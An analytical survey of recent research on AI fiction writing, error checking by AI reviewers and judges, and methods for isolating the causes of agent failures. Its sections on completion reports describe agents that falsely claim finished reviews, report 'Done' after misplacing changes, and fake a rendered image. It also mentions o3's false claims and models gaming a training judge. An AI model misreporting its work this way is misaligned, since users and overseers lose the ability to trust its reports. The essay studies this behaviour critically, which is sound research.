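The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. Each one divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. With only two options, those odds are reciprocals, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds of choosing the AI. Trained readers chose the AI about 27% of the time, which gives an odds ratio of 0.13. Read as ordinary odds, 0.13 would mean about 12%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's paper on the same experiment reports more lopsided results, perhaps because it counts the majority verdict on each pair. In that paper, experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and the AI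 writing in 62% after it.

The reversal was still large, and it wasn't limited to a few authors. Of the 30 fine-tuned models, 28 won more than half of their comparisons on quality. Fine-tuning also made the writing much harder to recognise as AI-generated. Pangram, a detection program, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, trained readers disliked the excerpts that Pangram rated most machine-like, partly because these had more clichés, but this pattern mostly disappeared afterwards.

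### What 450 words can show

GPT-4o lost clearly to trained writers when it only had instructions, but the same architecture beat them after ordinary fine-tuning at a median cost of $81 per author. For short passages, this is strong evidence against a basic limit. The fine-tuning used only finished books, without drafts or recordings of novelists at work, and it didn't require a new kind of memory or a model of the physical world. Imitations were not noticeably better for authors with more published text, so the amount of data was probably not the obstacle either.

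The human writers were at some disadvantage. They had 20 samples of an author's work, while the model had trained on all of it, and they had to write in someone else's voice, which most of them don't do for a living. The fine-tuned result is also based on only 30 AI excerpts. For trained readers' judgments of quality, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 63%, so the model may have been only slightly better than the writers, but the results still show that a language model can write a good paragraph.

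The experiment provides little evidence about how well models can write novels. The instructions specified what happened in each passage, whereas a novelist has to invent the events, keep the characters consistent for 300 pages and write a first chapter that readers will understand differently once they have finished the last. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that models could not do this on their own at the time.

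It also provides little evidence about original voice. Han Kang had already developed her style, and the model learned it from her books. To test originality, researchers would have to ask writers and models to write in a voice that doesn't imitate anyone's, then have well-read judges look for its sources.

### Why models write alike

The learning-signal explanation accounts well for the faults of prompted models. Developers train models to produce what human raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer what is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They model the reward that a response *y* receives as

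reward = true quality + α × log(probability of *y* under the base model).

The base model was trained on a large amount of text, so the probability it assigns to a response is a rough measure of how conventional the response is. If α is above zero, raters reward convention for its own sake. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had marked equally correct, and got 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

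Preference training then sharpens the model's habits. Among responses of equal true quality, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to the base model's probabilities raised to the power

γ = 1 + α/β,

where β sets how strongly training holds the model close to the base model. Suppose a base model asked for a metaphor about time chooses a river 40% of the time, a weaver 20%, and four other images 10% each. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.19, γ is 4. The trained model now chooses the river 93% of the time and the four other images about 1% of the time between them, although all six metaphors were equally good. (The metaphor figures and β are invented.)

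Zhang and colleagues' α may partly measure a reasonable preference for clarity, since one of two equally correct answers can be clearer, and clear writing is often conventional. The responses were also general chatbot answers, not fiction. But the direction of the effect fits the fine-tuning experiment, in which general readers already preferred the prompted models' prose. If developers' raters have similar tastes, the models have a training signal for prose, but it has taught them to please readers who want something different from what literary editors want.

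Some of the sameness comes from training data rather than raters. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research that traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in the data used after pretraining.

The best-known evidence that different models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The paper gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, where 1 is identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river, and less often to a weaver.

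Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request will always look alike on this scale. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20–32% still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two or three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Answers about time were also among the least varied across Schaeffer and colleagues' 12 topics. Their 15 more recent models gave somewhat more varied answers on that topic, but 80.5% of the answers still included a river, compared with 90.2% in a set that Jiang and colleagues had collected.

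Neither study collected metaphors from people, so neither shows that models are less varied than writers. Russell and colleagues did compare AI stories with human ones. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how unusual a story's narrative choices were, human stories averaged 0.71 and AI stories 0.49. But this compares five models with many authors, and any one author also repeats herself. The sameness matters less to someone reading a single story than to a magazine editor with 500 submissions from the same few models.

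A user can reduce this lack of variety without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues asked for several responses along with the probability of each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one. The probabilities may be unnecessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that just asking for many answers worked about as well, at least on tasks that call for a list. More varied writing isn't necessarily better, though, and someone still has to choose which response to keep.

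The learning-signal explanation could be tested directly by training two copies of a model on the same pairs of stories, one on general readers' choices and the other on trained writers' choices. If experts who did not know which copy wrote each story preferred the second copy's work, the raters' taste would be a large part of the problem.

### Newer models and longer fiction

Several studies find that AI matches or beats human writers on short texts, mostly as judged by readers who aren't literary experts or whose training is unclear. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), blinded human raters found AI and human stories largely indistinguishable in quality. The AI stories scored significantly higher on two of 11 measures, authenticity and elaboration. A model that judged the same stories gave every AI story full marks for originality, which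 is a good reason not to use models as the only judges.

More than 86,000 people took a New York Times quiz in 2026, and 54% of their choices favoured AI passages, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. But the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that the newspaper had asked the AI to pick a strong piece of human writing and then write its own version. The AI therefore chose the passage it would be compared with and had a good text to work from. FlowingData (2026) adds that such short passages don't need sustained coherence.

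Literary prizes could provide a tougher blind test, but the two most prominent cases of 2026 are disputed. Critics and Pangram identified "The Serpent in the Grove", which won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, as AI writing. Prospect's *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines* reports that its author denies this and that the prize's organisers investigated and were satisfied that he had not used AI. Pangram also flagged the winner of the Caine Prize for African Writing. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Fall of Award-Winning Literature* reports that the author's agency says the work is his own and that the organisers are still investigating. Neither story is evidence of what models can do unless someone establishes that a model wrote it.

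In longer fiction, the latest models still seem to resolve their plots too early. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with the researchers' own creative-writing model on seven measures of a first chapter. Opus 4.8 did best on three, including keeping a consistent viewpoint. Both frontier models scored below 8% on leaving a mystery unresolved at the end of the chapter, while the specialised model scored 32.2%. This fits the complaint about tidy endings and suggests that the habit comes from how developers train general assistants. But the researchers were testing their own model, and the comparison covered first chapters rather than whole books.

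Studies of AI-generated books rarely ask anyone to read a whole book. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) produced books averaging 49,000 words, but its annotators judged each from five sampled passages, and their agreement was only 0.17. The multilingual *MultiGhostBench* (2026) also used five passages. Readers can judge fluency from five passages, but not whether the ending follows from the beginning. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) had GPT-5 write only first chapters of about 5,000 words, partly to avoid the loss of coherence that comes with length.

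Translation offers a hint of how well models write at length. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), keen readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word excerpts. They had trouble telling which was which but still preferred the human versions, and the quality of the AI translations varied more within a book. A translator gets the plot, characters and much of the voice from the original, so a model writing its own novel would have more chances to go wrong.

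In a proper test, experienced novelists and current models would write short novels from the same premise, and trained readers would read every page without knowing which were written by AI. This would be slow and expensive, which is probably why researchers keep testing excerpts.

### Whether the author matters

Some critics think these comparisons are misguided because part of a book's value comes from the person who wrote it. The Indian Express' *When AI vies for literary glory* argues that literature includes the daily drudgery of writing and the search for words that fit one's experience. ArtsHub's *AI might have just won a literary prize* distinguishes communication, which a machine can manage, from communion between people.

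The usual reply is that a blind judgment tests only the text, and that a bad story is no better because a person suffered over it. The Straits Times' *AI stories aren’t inevitably ‘not art’* similarly argues that whether readers think a story is good matters more than whether AI wrote it. But its writer admits that part of what he enjoys in Zadie Smith's novels is the sense of a living author whose work changes over her life.

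It is unclear how much ordinary readers care. *AI-written stories fool readers just fine. It is knowing that ruins it* (The Indian Express) describes a study in which 2,587 Americans rated ChatGPT's stories above published ones, but rated any story higher when they believed a person had written it. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect from labelling stories as human or AI. Stories labelled as human averaged 4.72 and those labelled as AI 4.52, a difference that chance could easily explain.

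Both sides can be right about different things. Blind reading is the right way to judge whether a model writes worse than a practitioner, because that question is about the text. It cannot test the critics' claim, because it hides who wrote the text, which is what they care about. Their claim is also easy for writers to adopt after losing a blind comparison. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon told writers that they had preferred AI passages, many began to see the purpose of writing in process and intention rather than the quality of the prose. That may be a sensible view of literature, but writers who retreat to it are no longer arguing that humans write better paragraphs.

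## Reliable error checking

Error checking should be easier to score than prose, because good editors can disagree about a short story but a proof with a false step is wrong whoever reads it. Error checking also matters more than prose to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised for a week, since small mistakes add up unless something catches them.

Error checking involves three skills. An agent may have to find errors in other people's work, as a referee does with a submitted paper. It also has to find its own errors, which is harder because the misunderstanding that caused an error can also hide it. Finally, it has to tell whether the work is finished by comparing what it has done with what someone asked for. An agent can be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, a bookkeeping agent might spot every wrong total in a colleague's ledger, then report that it has checked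 all twelve months when it opened only nine.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a checker's flags that point to real errors. Recall is the share of real errors that the checker flags.

Suppose a calculation has 1,000 steps and 10 of them are wrong. A checker finds 8 of the 10, so its recall is 80%. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 correct steps, or about 50. Only 8 of its 58 flags are real errors, so its precision is about 14%. The checker is right about 95% of all the steps, but most of its flags are wrong because errors are so rare. The next table shows how precision changes with the rate of false alarms.

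| Sound steps wrongly flagged | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 50 | 14% |
| 1% | about 10 | 45% |
| 0.1% | about 1 | 89% |

A checker with 14% precision can still help a human reviewer, who can find eight errors by reading 58 flagged steps instead of 1,000. But an unsupervised agent that changes all 58 steps might fix eight and damage 50 that were correct.

### Errors in published papers

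Papers from 2023 found that language models rarely corrected their own reasoning without outside feedback, such as a failed test. The models were somewhat better at finding other people's errors. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023) used 13 short computer science papers, each written with one deliberate error. GPT-4 found seven, according to the survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025). Since then, models have learned to reason at length before answering, and researchers now test them on full-length published papers.

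*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong et al., May 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The papers' own authors had acknowledged every error. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Over eight runs, models rarely found the same errors again. Given four attempts, o3 found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures.

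Seven months later, *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reported much better results for a checker built on GPT-5. One pass looked for mistakes in AI papers, and a second removed false alarms. People confirmed 263 of 316 flags, a precision of 83.2%. The checker also found 60% of the 90 errors that the researchers had planted in copies of their own papers.

A newer model and the second pass probably explain some of the difference, but the two studies also counted false alarms differently. SPOT treats every flag that doesn't match a known error as false. o3's scores suggest that it raised roughly 300 flags, so its precision could not have been much above 30% even if it had found all 91 errors. Bianchi and colleagues had people examine each flag, and AI papers evidently contain plenty of small mistakes. Under SPOT's rule, with one known error in each of their 60 papers, 316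 flags would have given a precision of at most 19%.

SPOT's rule doesn't explain everything, though. Experts examined the unmatched flags from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two papers and found only one real mistake, a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres. Two papers are a small sample, but most of o3's unmatched flags may well have been wrong.

The GPT-5 checker also had an easier task. The 263 confirmed errors it found included wrong cross-references and typos in formulas, and human reviewers considered only 86 of them potentially substantive. The researchers chose papers in which the checker had already flagged something substantive, which may have raised its precision. Planted errors may also be easier to find than errors that a real paper's authors and referees missed.

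In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested the tool (PAT) on 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT, which are among its hardest material. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single call. With PAT, which divides a paper into sections and uses more computing power on the difficult ones, the same model found 89.7%. Neither figure is comparable with o3's 21.1%, which covers all types of error and comes from a stricter grader.

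Jayaram and colleagues give no precision for this test. They explain that running a model more often is a poor solution. If each run raises ten issues and has a 10% chance of including a critical error among them, a person has to read about 100 issues to find one critical error. When authors at two conferences tried an earlier version of PAT, only 56% of respondents at one and 65% at the other found its feedback mostly or entirely factual. Even so, over a third of respondents at the second conference, ICML, said it had found a significant theoretical error.

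### Comparisons with human checkers

A human referee might do no better than a recall of 60%. The best comparison with people is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), in which 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own referees and others from AI agents that could also read the papers' code and data.

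| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best referee on each paper, but a larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were worth making. The AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms per paper, which may have helped them by forcing them to leave out small points. The referees had no limit and averaged about nine.

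An AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a given human referee had made, and a second human referee raised 26%. So even experts normally raise only a small share of each other's points.

The agents often made mistakes that a careful reader would avoid. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air-quality paper for ignoring a known bias in its data, although the paper included an equation that corrected the bias. Agents also demanded things that researchers in a field don't expect, such as the public release of files that particle physicists normally keep within their collaboration.

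*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared models' verdicts on proofs with grades from human experts. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound proofs a model accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects, ranged from about 77% for a small open model to 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some models repeated a flawed step as if it were valid, while others filled a gap with their own argument and then passed the proof.

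*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026) finds that most frontier models can get close to the human grade, but that even the strongest seldom match it exactly. How far this falls short of human graders depends on how often two of them give the same mark.

How well models review code depends heavily on whether someone has written down what counts as an error. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a model agreed with the majority of human reviewers 85% of the time on whether code broke an explicit requirement. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models on synthetic and real code changes. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.847 on the synthetic changes and 0.066 on the real ones.

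That drop may exaggerate the weakness, because real code can contain unlabelled defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) deals with this by checking only whether a reviewer finds the one known defect in each change, and scoring the usefulness of its comments separately.

Agents have even more difficulty when they have to discover a bug by using a program. In *SWEeper-Bench* (October 2026), the best of 15 agents, Grok 4.6 in Cursor's harness, passed 59.0% of the tasks. Nearly all of the agents' failures came from missing the bug, and they rarely broke anything that worked.

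Still, AI can help find errors that specialists have missed. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems, and a later human review led to the corrected version.

### The Remote Labor Index judge

The Center for AI Safety tried to automate the human judging used to calculate its automation rates. Its judge is an agent that opens and inspects the AI's files and the professional's in real applications, then decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The center set a single threshold so that the judge accepted about as much of the work of four older models and agents as human judges had. The center then used the judge to evaluate work from two newer models.

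| Whose work | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models and agents, used for tuning | 3.3% | about 3% | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). It could therefore show which of two models is better, but not how much of either model's work a client would accept.

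The threshold guaranteed the match on the older models, so that match is weak evidence that the judge ever worked well. The judge could have accepted the right number of projects but the wrong ones. On GPT-5.5's work, it accepted about 43 of 240 projects, while people accepted 15. Even if the 43 included all 15, about two thirds of the judge's acceptances were wrong, although it would have correctly rejected 88% of the unacceptable work. As with the 1,000 steps, even a fairly low error rate can make most of a checker's positive results wrong when what it is looking for is rare.

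The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging a project takes the same software skills as doing it. To catch GPT-5.5's faked bathroom picture, for example, a judge has to open the 3D model and look at its shape. An agent that can't reliably operate the program won't do this. This could also explain why the judge has trouble with work from newer AI models. Corrupt files and eight-second videos are easy to spot, but the flaws in better work may show only when someone opens the source files.

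This is plausible but untested. The judge might open a ring design correctly and still fail to identify rounded prongs as a poor choice. If a person opened every file and gave the judge clear pictures from all sides, any remaining overestimate would have to come from errors in evaluating the work itself.

The agents that did the projects also overestimated the quality of their own work, so the Center for AI Safety had a second agent send it back for revision. Acting as a demanding client, this critic opened files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The Center says this improved results, but it gives no scores without the critic. The critic wasn't fully reliable either, since GPT-5.5's fake picture still reached the human judges.

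### Reporting that the work is done

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents recognize, or at least report, that a job is unfinished. They gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit and the vetting of a collection of proofs. An agent got credit for a file if at least one line unique to that file appeared in its context. In 67.9% of runs, the agent still missed at least one file.

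The final report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. In 53% the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 28% it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. When an agent had read all the lines needed to see a defect, it reported the defect 83% of the time, so much of the problem was that agents hadn't read those lines.

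Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce this behaviour, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work. They also had no human comparison group, though people skip files too. They tested models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but not GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

Other studies also suggest that agents' claims to have finished a task are less reliable than their admissions that they haven't. Wang and colleagues compared agents' final reports with records of their work and found nine unsupported reports, all of which claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Agents in SWE-CoWork also reported finishing requirements that then failed their tests.

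In an example from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent passed 225 tests, put its changes in the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done". Asking an agent to check again doesn't always help. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to verify a task again, item by item. The agent said all ten items were complete, but a database column was missing, and the feature failed when the developer tried it.

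Some agents have the opposite problem and don't report success after reaching their goal. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tests agents that move around and handle objects. The open model InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of them it never reported success and mostly just kept moving.

### Why checking is unreliable

Rewards for appearing finished are the most likely cause of false reports. If a grader sees only the final message, a confident summary can score higher than an admission that three files are unread. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed this kind of grading for o3's false claims about its own actions and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. But the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Either that remedy was too narrow or the rewards are only part of the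 cause.

The length of the material matters more when a model checks other people's work. Kim and colleagues think agents falsely claim that something is missing because they lose details when summarising what they have read. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, F1 was 15 times lower on large code changes than on small ones. However, a short context window can't explain the unread files in Smyth and colleagues' test, because they made sure all the files would fit.

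Confirmed errors are also scarce. Son and colleagues' first filter left about 27,000 comments and retraction notices that pointed to a specific error, but only 83 papers remained after they limited these to recent papers and errors that the authors admitted. Developers can easily plant errors, but the gap between synthetic and real code changes suggests that skill at finding planted errors may not carry over to real ones. Labels can also be wrong. When experts audited 152 cases from three physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), they traced 148 to faults in the benchmark or its grader and only four to the model. A checker trained on such labels would learn to reject correct answers.

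Training a checker can help even with imperfect labels, as DeepSeekMath found when it used a trained model to score each step of a solution. But more labels may not be the main need in mathematics. Naik and colleagues found 12 prompts that together let a small open model catch all but 3 of 140 flawed proofs, with no further training. Under one prompt, the model had to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial, so its habit of filling gaps helped it find them. The model also rejected many sound proofs with these prompts, so the researchers combined the verdicts from a different set by vote, which raised balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 percentage points.

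A second checker is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a second checker, as accurate as the first, examines only the 58 flagged steps in the example. If its mistakes are independent, it keeps about six of the eight real errors and two or three of the 50 false alarms, which raises precision from 14% to about 72%. If it shares the first checker's misunderstanding on half of the false alarms, it keeps about 26 of them, and precision rises to only about 20%.

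AI checkers seem to resemble one another. In Kim and colleagues' study, two AI reviewers' criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs, compared with 3% for two human referees, even though the AI reviewers came from three companies. Some of this overlap may come from giving all the AI reviewers the same instructions and the same limit of five criticisms. A critic from another company can still help, as it did when judges from other model families exposed answers from a model that had only learned to satisfy its training judge. But *Bigger Isn't Always Better* found that combining several models did not improve code review, so using a critic from another company doesn't guarantee that it will make different mistakes.

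## How to tell the causes apart

A low score usually fits several explanations. If an agent keeps a company's books badly, it may have seen too little of how bookkeepers work, had too little useful feedback in training, or lost track of the January invoices by December. The best way to choose between these explanations is to vary one suspected cause at a time and hold the others fixed. A cause gains support when varying it changes the score and varying the others does not.

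A remedy that helps is evidence for a particular cause only if other remedies don't help as much. Suppose a page of notes about the client raises the agent's success rate from 10% to 40%. If extra training without the notes and a larger budget each raise it to 40% too, the agent may have needed more help of any kind, rather than a better memory.

People should get the same change as the model, because the notes might help a bookkeeper who is new to the client just as much. Both scores would then rise and the gap would stay the same. Hardly any experiments on these kinds of work test people both before and after the change.

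Even a change that closes the gap may do so by avoiding the cause rather than fixing it. The Mac recipes partly did this by replacing clicks with typed commands.

### What to change

| Suspected cause | Change | Result if the suspicion is right | Usual confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Add recordings of practitioners at work | The model improves more than a copy trained on as much finished work | The recordings also show which results practitioners accept |
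| Missing learning signal | Add a reward on the same tasks | The gap closes, and judges who had no part in the training agree | The model also gets more practice |
| Short context or no lasting memory | Supply all the information, shorten the job or add notes | The model matches a practitioner who has the same material | Notes contain someone else's planning, and short jobs leave fewer chances for mistakes |
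| Architecture | Replace the visual encoder, the memory or the learning rule, with the same data and computing power | The new design closes the gap and the old one does not | Engineers have spent longer tuning one of the designs |
| The test itself | Keep the weights and change the harness, budget or grader | The gap shrinks or disappears | A new harness can do part of the work |

Outsiders can rarely test whether a frontier model's architecture is the cause of a failure. For example, a model might be unable to follow a line through a tangle because of its visual encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers the rest of the model can use. To test this, a developer would have to train two models that differ only in the encoder. Each design would need the same number of trial runs to find its best settings, since otherwise the more familiar one would have an advantage. This is affordable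 for a small model, but the result may not hold for a large one.

Shortening a job is a relatively easy way to test whether its length causes the failures. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave agents 69 software tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 large requests about the same code. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best result in November 2026, completing every request in the chain in 18.5% of its attempts. Each request starts from the code the agent wrote for the earlier ones, so an early mistake can spoil the rest.

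Zeng and colleagues also have a reference solution for every request. Researchers could run the tenth request twice, once starting from the agent's own code and once from the reference code. If success were much higher on the reference code, earlier mistakes would be a large part of the problem. If it were equally low on both, the tenth request would be hard in itself. This comparison also has a small confound, because the agent would have to read reference code it hadn't written.

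### Changes that come in bundles

Fine-tuning changes a model's learning signal as well as its data, although researchers often treat it as a test for missing data. A copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on a novelist's books sees more of her prose, and it is also trained to predict her next word instead of to please raters. Training another copy on the same amount of prose by other good novelists would help separate the two effects. If that copy also beat the human writers on quality, though not on closeness to her style, the change in learning signal would be the more likely cause of the higher quality.

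Training a model to predict which research idea will win has the same ambiguity, because the model sees thousands of ideas as well as their outcomes. A control copy could train on the same pairs with the winners assigned at random, so it would see the ideas without learning which ones won. This control is worth running because even spurious rewards have improved one Qwen mathematics model.

A new harness can change what the model remembers, which tools it has and how many approaches it tries, all at once. For instance, Astra's better harness on ARC-AGI-3 preserved its reasoning and condensed long conversations, so we can't tell from the two scores how much each feature contributed.

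In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. One harness was a simple loop, one added a planner and a reviewer, and one made the model write a plan first. Changing the harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions by up to 28 percentage points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but Opus 4.7 gained the most from the two structured harnesses on these questions.

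Some of the 28-point difference may be due to the tools, because the simple loop had a web browser where the others had a search tool. The difference also depends on how crashed runs are counted, since a software defect stopped many runs in the structured harnesses. Excluding those runs instead of counting them as failures raises the difference from 14 points to 28, but on the easier questions it lowers the difference from 13 points to 3.

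Giving a model all the information it needs can also change more than its context. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, gave 12 models 61 software tasks in three ways, always with the same final requirements and checks:

| How the agent got the requirements | Tasks completed, all models | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 | Hy3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 40.3% | 59.0% | 27.9% | 21.3% |
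| In stages | 51.6% | 68.9% | 37.7% | 32.8% |
| In stages, with reports of failures | 64.1% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 36.1% |

The agents did worst when they had all the information at the start, but they should have done best then if missing information were the main obstacle. The all-requirements condition of SWE-CoWork is also evidence against that explanation.

The comparison doesn't show that working in stages caused the improvement. Agents in the staged conditions had more turns, and the evaluator left out any request the agent had already satisfied, so each new request was also a hint that something was missing. A fairer comparison would give the agent with the full list of requests the same number of turns, with messages that only told it to continue.

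If a change has little effect, the model may not have needed it or may not have been able to use it. Reports of failures added only about three points for both Astra and Hy3. Astra probably didn't need them, since it was already completing most tasks, while Hy3 probably couldn't use them, since it received twice as many and still failed. Grok 4.6 gained 26 points from the same reports, so an experiment on one model can be a poor guide to another.

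When several things change at once, a general way to separate their effects is to test every combination. *Corral*, the test in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), varies the model and the harness independently on a fixed set of tasks, which lets researchers measure the contribution of each. Sometimes, however, even a perfect experiment can't separate the contributions.

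### When two causes act together

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests an agent on a year of company accounts, with and without a memory for notes, and with and without extra bookkeeping training.

| | No extra training | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 10% | 15% |
| Memory | 15% | 50% |

A researcher who tested each change alone would see the success rate rise from 10% to 15% each time and conclude that neither change mattered much. Both changes together would give 20% if their effects added up, or 22.5% if each multiplied the success rate by 1.5. The actual figure is 50%, so each change must make the other more useful. Perhaps the untrained agent fills its memory with trivia because it doesn't know which facts about a supplier will matter in June, while the trained agent knows which facts will matter but has nowhere to write them down.

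The question of which cause was responsible then has no single answer. The total gain is 40 points. If the developer adds memory first, memory brings 5 points and training brings 35. If training comes first, it brings 5 and memory brings 35. Memory therefore accounts for either an eighth or seven eighths of the improvement, depending on an arbitrary choice of order. The table is useful for practical decisions, such as what to add next to an agent that already has a memory, but we can't use it to work out what share of the original failure was due to memory.

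The Shapley value, from game theory, credits each factor with its average gain over all the possible orders of adding them. Here it gives memory and training 20 points each. The shares always add up to the total, but a developer who added only memory would gain 5 points, not 20.

Real agents can show the reverse pattern. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and Google's calendar, document and file services. The agents received instructions for using each service, a page of general rules drawn from earlier agents' mistakes, both, or neither. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the OpenClaw harness completed 0% of the tasks with neither aid and 56% with both. For Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, either aid alone was enough to reach about 55–60%.

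The instructions would look essential if a study added them to an agent with neither aid, but useless if it removed them from an agent with both. For the invented bookkeeper, memory would look minor when added to the bare agent (a gain of 5 points) but essential when removed from the full one (a loss of 35). A study that only adds or only removes components can therefore badly misjudge either case. Li and colleagues think the remaining tasks may have been too hard for a second aid to help. They also refined both aids on the tasks they tested them on, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

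*Battery-Sim-Agent* (2026) reports a case in which several things were needed together. An agent estimated the hidden properties of a battery by repeatedly running a simulator and comparing the results with measurements. With a 32-billion-parameter model and the full harness, the average error was 3.3%. Removing the record of earlier rounds raised it to 32.9%, and keeping the record but using a 7-billion-parameter model gave 30.1%. More detailed feedback wasn't enough by itself either, because it made an ordinary numerical optimiser less accurate on the one case compared. The study covered only eight cases and used older models, but a tenfold change in error is large enough to take seriously.

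Interactions aren't always this important. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five common agent components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-criticism. For a small Llama model answering questions that need several facts, a formula that added up the five individual effects predicted held-out combinations better than one that also included interactions between pairs. Tools received 70% of the credit by Shapley value, and planning made the agent slightly worse.

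The effects depended on the model. Adding self-criticism to tools lowered the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised that of the 70-billion-parameter version by the same amount. This was a single run of 100 questions, so the equal size of the two changes is surely a coincidence. Still, a researcher who had tested only the small model would have advised against a component that may help the larger one.

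Telling the causes apart takes many runs. In *AgenticSTS* (2026), an agent won three of ten games without a set of written skills and six of ten with it. If the skills did nothing, a difference at least that large would still arise by chance more than a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the win rate from 30% to 60%, a researcher needs about 40 games in each group. Detecting the interaction in the bookkeeping example takes about 50 attempts in each of the four conditions. At the Remote Labor Index's usual limit of $50 per project, those 200 attempts could cost $10,000, not including the cost of judging the results.

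### Looking for patterns in the tasks

An easier approach is to leave the models unchanged and look for the kinds of task they do unexpectedly well or badly. One researcher tried this with METR's time-horizon data. If METR's curve predicts 50% success and a model succeeds 80% of the time, the task is easier for AI than its length suggests. The researcher averaged the differences between actual and predicted success over four models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) and looked for task properties that correlated with them.

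GPT-5.4 rated each task by entering its environment, with the same tools as an agent doing the job, and answering about 25 yes-or-no questions. These included whether the agent can easily check its score, whether the task is close to what developers train on, whether the agent can improve its answer in small steps without having to start again, and whether the task needs a new idea.

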